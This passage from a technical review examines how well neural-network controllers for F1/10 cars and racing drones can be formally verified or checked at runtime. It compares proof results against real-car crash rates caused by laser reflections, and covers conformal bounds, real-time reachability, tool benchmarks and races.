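| TD3, both sizes | 61 | Neither proved |

The limit was therefore about 40 rays, or 4% of the 1,081 in a full scan. Even the proof with 41 rays left out 4 mm of the starting range, because two of the 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours, when the researchers stopped them.

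For the first TD3 network in the table, each 5 mm piece took 79 minutes to verify on average. All 40 pieces took about 53 hours of computing for 7 seconds of driving, although a machine with many cores can run them in parallel. The networks accounted for only about a tenth of that time. The rest went into the models of the car and especially the laser, which is why a larger network was sometimes quicker to verify than a smaller one. How sharply a network reacted also affected verification. In simulation, two DDPG networks that had needed smaller pieces or that the tool could not verify drove very different paths from nearly the same start.

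### The same networks on the real car

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a vehicle's behaviour in the simulator and in the physical world. To measure it, Ivanov and colleagues drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the simulated one. They tested each of the 12 networks with 21 rays ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away.

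| Network | Complete proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | No | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
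| TD3, five networks | Yes | 8 to 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 each |
| TD3, one network | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two DDPG networks with a complete proof crashed in 18 of 20 runs with the surfaces uncovered, while one without a proof crashed in only 2 of 10. These crashes don't contradict the proof, because Verisig proved only that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls if it starts in the given range, moves as the equations predict, and receives the true distance to the wall on every ray. In the real corridor, reflections made some of the walls look like open space, so the last condition was false.

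Ivanov and colleagues checked this explanation by removing five rays at random around the bend in the simulator. The first DDPG network, whose proof was complete, drove safely in only 24% of simulated runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two TD3 networks. The equations of motion hadn't changed, so false laser readings alone were enough to cause the crashes. The researchers then tried and failed to train a network that could handle missing rays.

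With the surfaces covered, networks with a complete proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and networks without one in 45 of 50 (90%). These results support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that the proofs were strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. A failed proof is a poor sign of danger because it often means only that the enclosures grew too large. With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than the proof did. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

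### Putting laser faults into the proof

The obvious way to fix a wrong sensor model is to build a better one. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, trained a model of the faults on laser scans from 115 of the real runs. For each position and heading, a small network predicts which of the 21 rays will be lost to reflections, and the simulator sets those rays to their maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the correct scan before it reaches the steering network.

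Waite and colleagues then proved that one of the TD3 networks, together with the denoiser, would take the bend safely from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. They had to split that range into 8,236 pieces, most of them 0.025 mm wide. The proof took about 24,600 hours of computing, compared with about 90 hours for the same steering network in 2019. Much of the increase arises because the program has to follow two cases whenever it can't rule out that a ray is lost.

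This proof has a more realistic premise than the one from 2019, but it is still uncertain. The fault model predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on. A larger version reached 100% but is harder to verify. Crash rates in simulations with the fault model were close to the real ones for some networks and far off for others. One DDPG network was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 real ones. The model predicts a single pattern of faults for each position and heading, so the proof doesn't cover a surface that reflects the laser on one lap but not on the next.

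Waite and colleagues didn't test the denoiser on the real car. They write that all 12 original networks had been proved safe for perfect laser readings, whereas the 2019 results show complete proofs for only seven.

Another approach is to prove safety for all sensor errors up to a certain size, and use data to choose that size. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that uses a neural network and a filter to estimate, from 21 laser rays, how far it is from its intended path. The car then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimate.

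*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to bound new ones. In its simplest form, it takes the largest error from each of 1,000 runs, sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and uses the 951st as the bound. A new run drawn in the same way then has at least a 95% chance of staying within it. Geng and colleagues set separate bounds for different regions of the track because most of the error occurs near the bend. They chose these bounds so that the 95% applies to the whole run. Verisig then encloses every run whose errors stay within the bounds.

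The steering rule creates many branches, since the program must follow both directions whenever it can't determine the sign. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger enclosure to keep the number manageable. The table shows the smallest distance to a wall that they could prove for 5 seconds of driving.

| Most branches kept per step | Proven distance to the walls | Computing time |
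|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

Beyond 100 branches, more computing does not improve the proven distance. The equations of motion treat the car as a point, so whether 0.21 m is enough depends on the car's shape. If the distance is measured from the centre of a car 0.48 m long and 0.20 m wide, a corner touches the wall when the car turns about 31 degrees towards it. The 0.3 m that Ivanov and colleagues required is enough at any heading, because the car's corners are 0.26 m from its centre.

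The 95% guarantee covers only one bend. If a lap has four such bends and the errors in each are independent, the guarantee for the whole lap falls to 0.95⁴, or 81%. The guarantee also applies only to runs that resemble the recorded ones, so a new reflective door along the corridor could invalidate it.

### Computing reachable sets while driving

A proof made in advance has to cover everything that might happen from every starting state, but a program running on the car knows the current state and only has to check a short time ahead. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a program for an F1/10 car. Twenty times a second, it takes the steering command the main controller proposes and computes a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second under that command. It has 25 milliseconds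 for this, and if time remains, it repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which makes the boxes tighter.

If the boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, a slower safety controller takes over. The main controller regains control once it has proposed only safe commands for 1.5 seconds. Because the check looks only at commands, it works for a neural network of any size.

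Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulated traffic, each in 60 one-minute runs without the check and 60 with it. They varied the speed, the number of cars and whether there were obstacles.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no check | Runs with a collision, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers by camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
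| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The check eliminated collisions for the path follower and greatly reduced them for the neural network. The results show more collisions for the gap follower, although Musau and colleagues say there were fewer. All ten collisions it had while using the check happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars, where it had none without the check.

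Unlike REVEL's shield, the safety controller has no proof of its own, so collisions remain possible. The check shows that the proposed command is safe for one second, but not that the safety controller could still avoid a collision afterwards. The car may therefore enter an inevitable collision state before the check reacts. The check also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. A longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in later tests, but the slow safety controller then drove much more of the time.

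Uncertainty about the car has a similar effect. When Musau and colleagues assumed they knew the car's parameters and position exactly, the neural network was in control 80% of the time. With parameters up to 20% off, the total area of the boxes was five times as large, and the network was in control 63% of the time. With parameters up to 45% off and a realistic position estimate, the boxes covered so much of the track that the network was in control less than 2% of the time.

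A newer filter learns the Hamilton-Jacobi value in advance instead of computing boxes on board. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes its use on a physical F1TENTH car, where it corrected a deliberately unreliable planner. During training, a simulated adversary disturbed the car to prepare the filter for differences between the simulator and the hardware, including a delay of about 50 milliseconds. At the simulator's top speed of 10 m/s, a car travels half a metre in that time.

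The car received its position from external motion-capture cameras because position estimates from its own laser scanner drifted badly at higher speeds. The experiment tests whether the filter works despite delays and an inexact model of the car, but using the cameras avoids the sensor problem that made the 2019 proofs inapplicable.

### How far verification reaches in 2026

The fastest verification tools now need only seconds or minutes for some problems, but the vehicles they can handle are still simpler than racing drones. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on 12 standard problems with neural controllers. In one problem, the vehicle has a position, speed and heading, like the F1/10 car. The slowest of the tools that succeeded took four and a half hours to prove the vehicle safe over 50 steps. The researchers' own tool, CLIPPER, took 79 seconds,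 and another tool, CORA, took 13.

CLIPPER first encloses the states in upright boxes and, if those are too loose, tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. It can also split the set of states partway through a run, which gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start into the same number of pieces. CORA probably does better on turning vehicles because its shapes, unlike upright boxes, can tilt with the set of states.

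None of the six tools could verify the quadcopter, which has 12 numbers in its state and also flies for 50 steps. Four tried and failed, and the other two don't support the problem. The number of dimensions isn't the only obstacle, because CLIPPER took just 15 seconds to compute the reachable states of an aircraft that also has 12, over 20 steps. (That aircraft breaks its safety rule, so there was nothing to prove.)

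These results are for discrete-time versions of the problems, which use Euler's method and check for unsafe states only at each step, so even a successful proof would not rule out a collision between steps. As Akinwande and colleagues point out, a tool's performance can also differ in continuous time, so their comparison doesn't show that tools can't verify the continuous version of the quadcopter problem. The yearly competition that the problems come from, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), includes continuous motion.

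Researchers often simplify the drone to make quadcopter problems manageable. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) models a drone with six numbers in its state and linear equations of motion. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons controls the drone as it avoids two spherical obstacles. The simulated Delft drone has 17 numbers in its state. Its winning flight lasted 16.56 seconds at 500 commands a second, so a program would have to pass an enclosure through the network 8,280 times to verify it, compared with 70 times for the F1/10 car.

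Verifying a safety function that works around any obstacle may be easier than verifying a whole flight. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes a learned barrier function that depends on the vehicle's position and velocity relative to an obstacle, so it can be used on a new map without retraining. For a simple vehicle in a plane, the formal check covers obstacles with a radius of 0.6 to 1.5 m and approach speeds of up to 3.54 m/s. The paper also reports trials on a simulated quadcopter, on maps with one to four spheres. A racing drone approaching a gate at 20 m/s is far outside the speed range checked for the planar vehicle.

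### Races as a check on the simulator

No verification tool has handled anything close to a complete racing drone with its camera, so the evidence that simulated training carries over to real drones comes from flying them. A race exposes the policy to what the simulator left out. The Delft drone's win in April 2025 shows that a policy trained entirely in simulation can fly a real course at up to 28 m/s. The win is much weaker evidence about crashes, because the winning policy succeeded in 5 of 7 flights, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. The most reliable policy succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, which gives a narrower range of 75% to 96%.

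Simulated success rates predicted the real ones poorly here because the simulator left out the camera system's errors. The F1/10 car had the same problem. Its designers modelled its motion well enough, but false sensor readings caused the crashes. Varying mass or thrust more in simulation would not have prevented either vehicle's failures.

Drone racing returned to Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Most of the drones in one four-drone race crashed, and a gate strike decided the final. These races are good evidence that racing in traffic was still unreliable nine months after the successful solo flights of 2025. There were too few of them to estimate a crash rate, and a list of crashes doesn't show whether the cause was a perception error, poor control or interference by rivals.

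Flight recordings could help separate these causes. After a crash, a team can compare each recorded camera estimate, motor response and rival position with the range its simulator allows. If the position estimate leaves that range before the drone hits a gate, the team should work on its sensor model first. If every recorded value stays within range, the simulator already covers the conditions of the crash, so the team can search it for a similar failure without breaking another drone.
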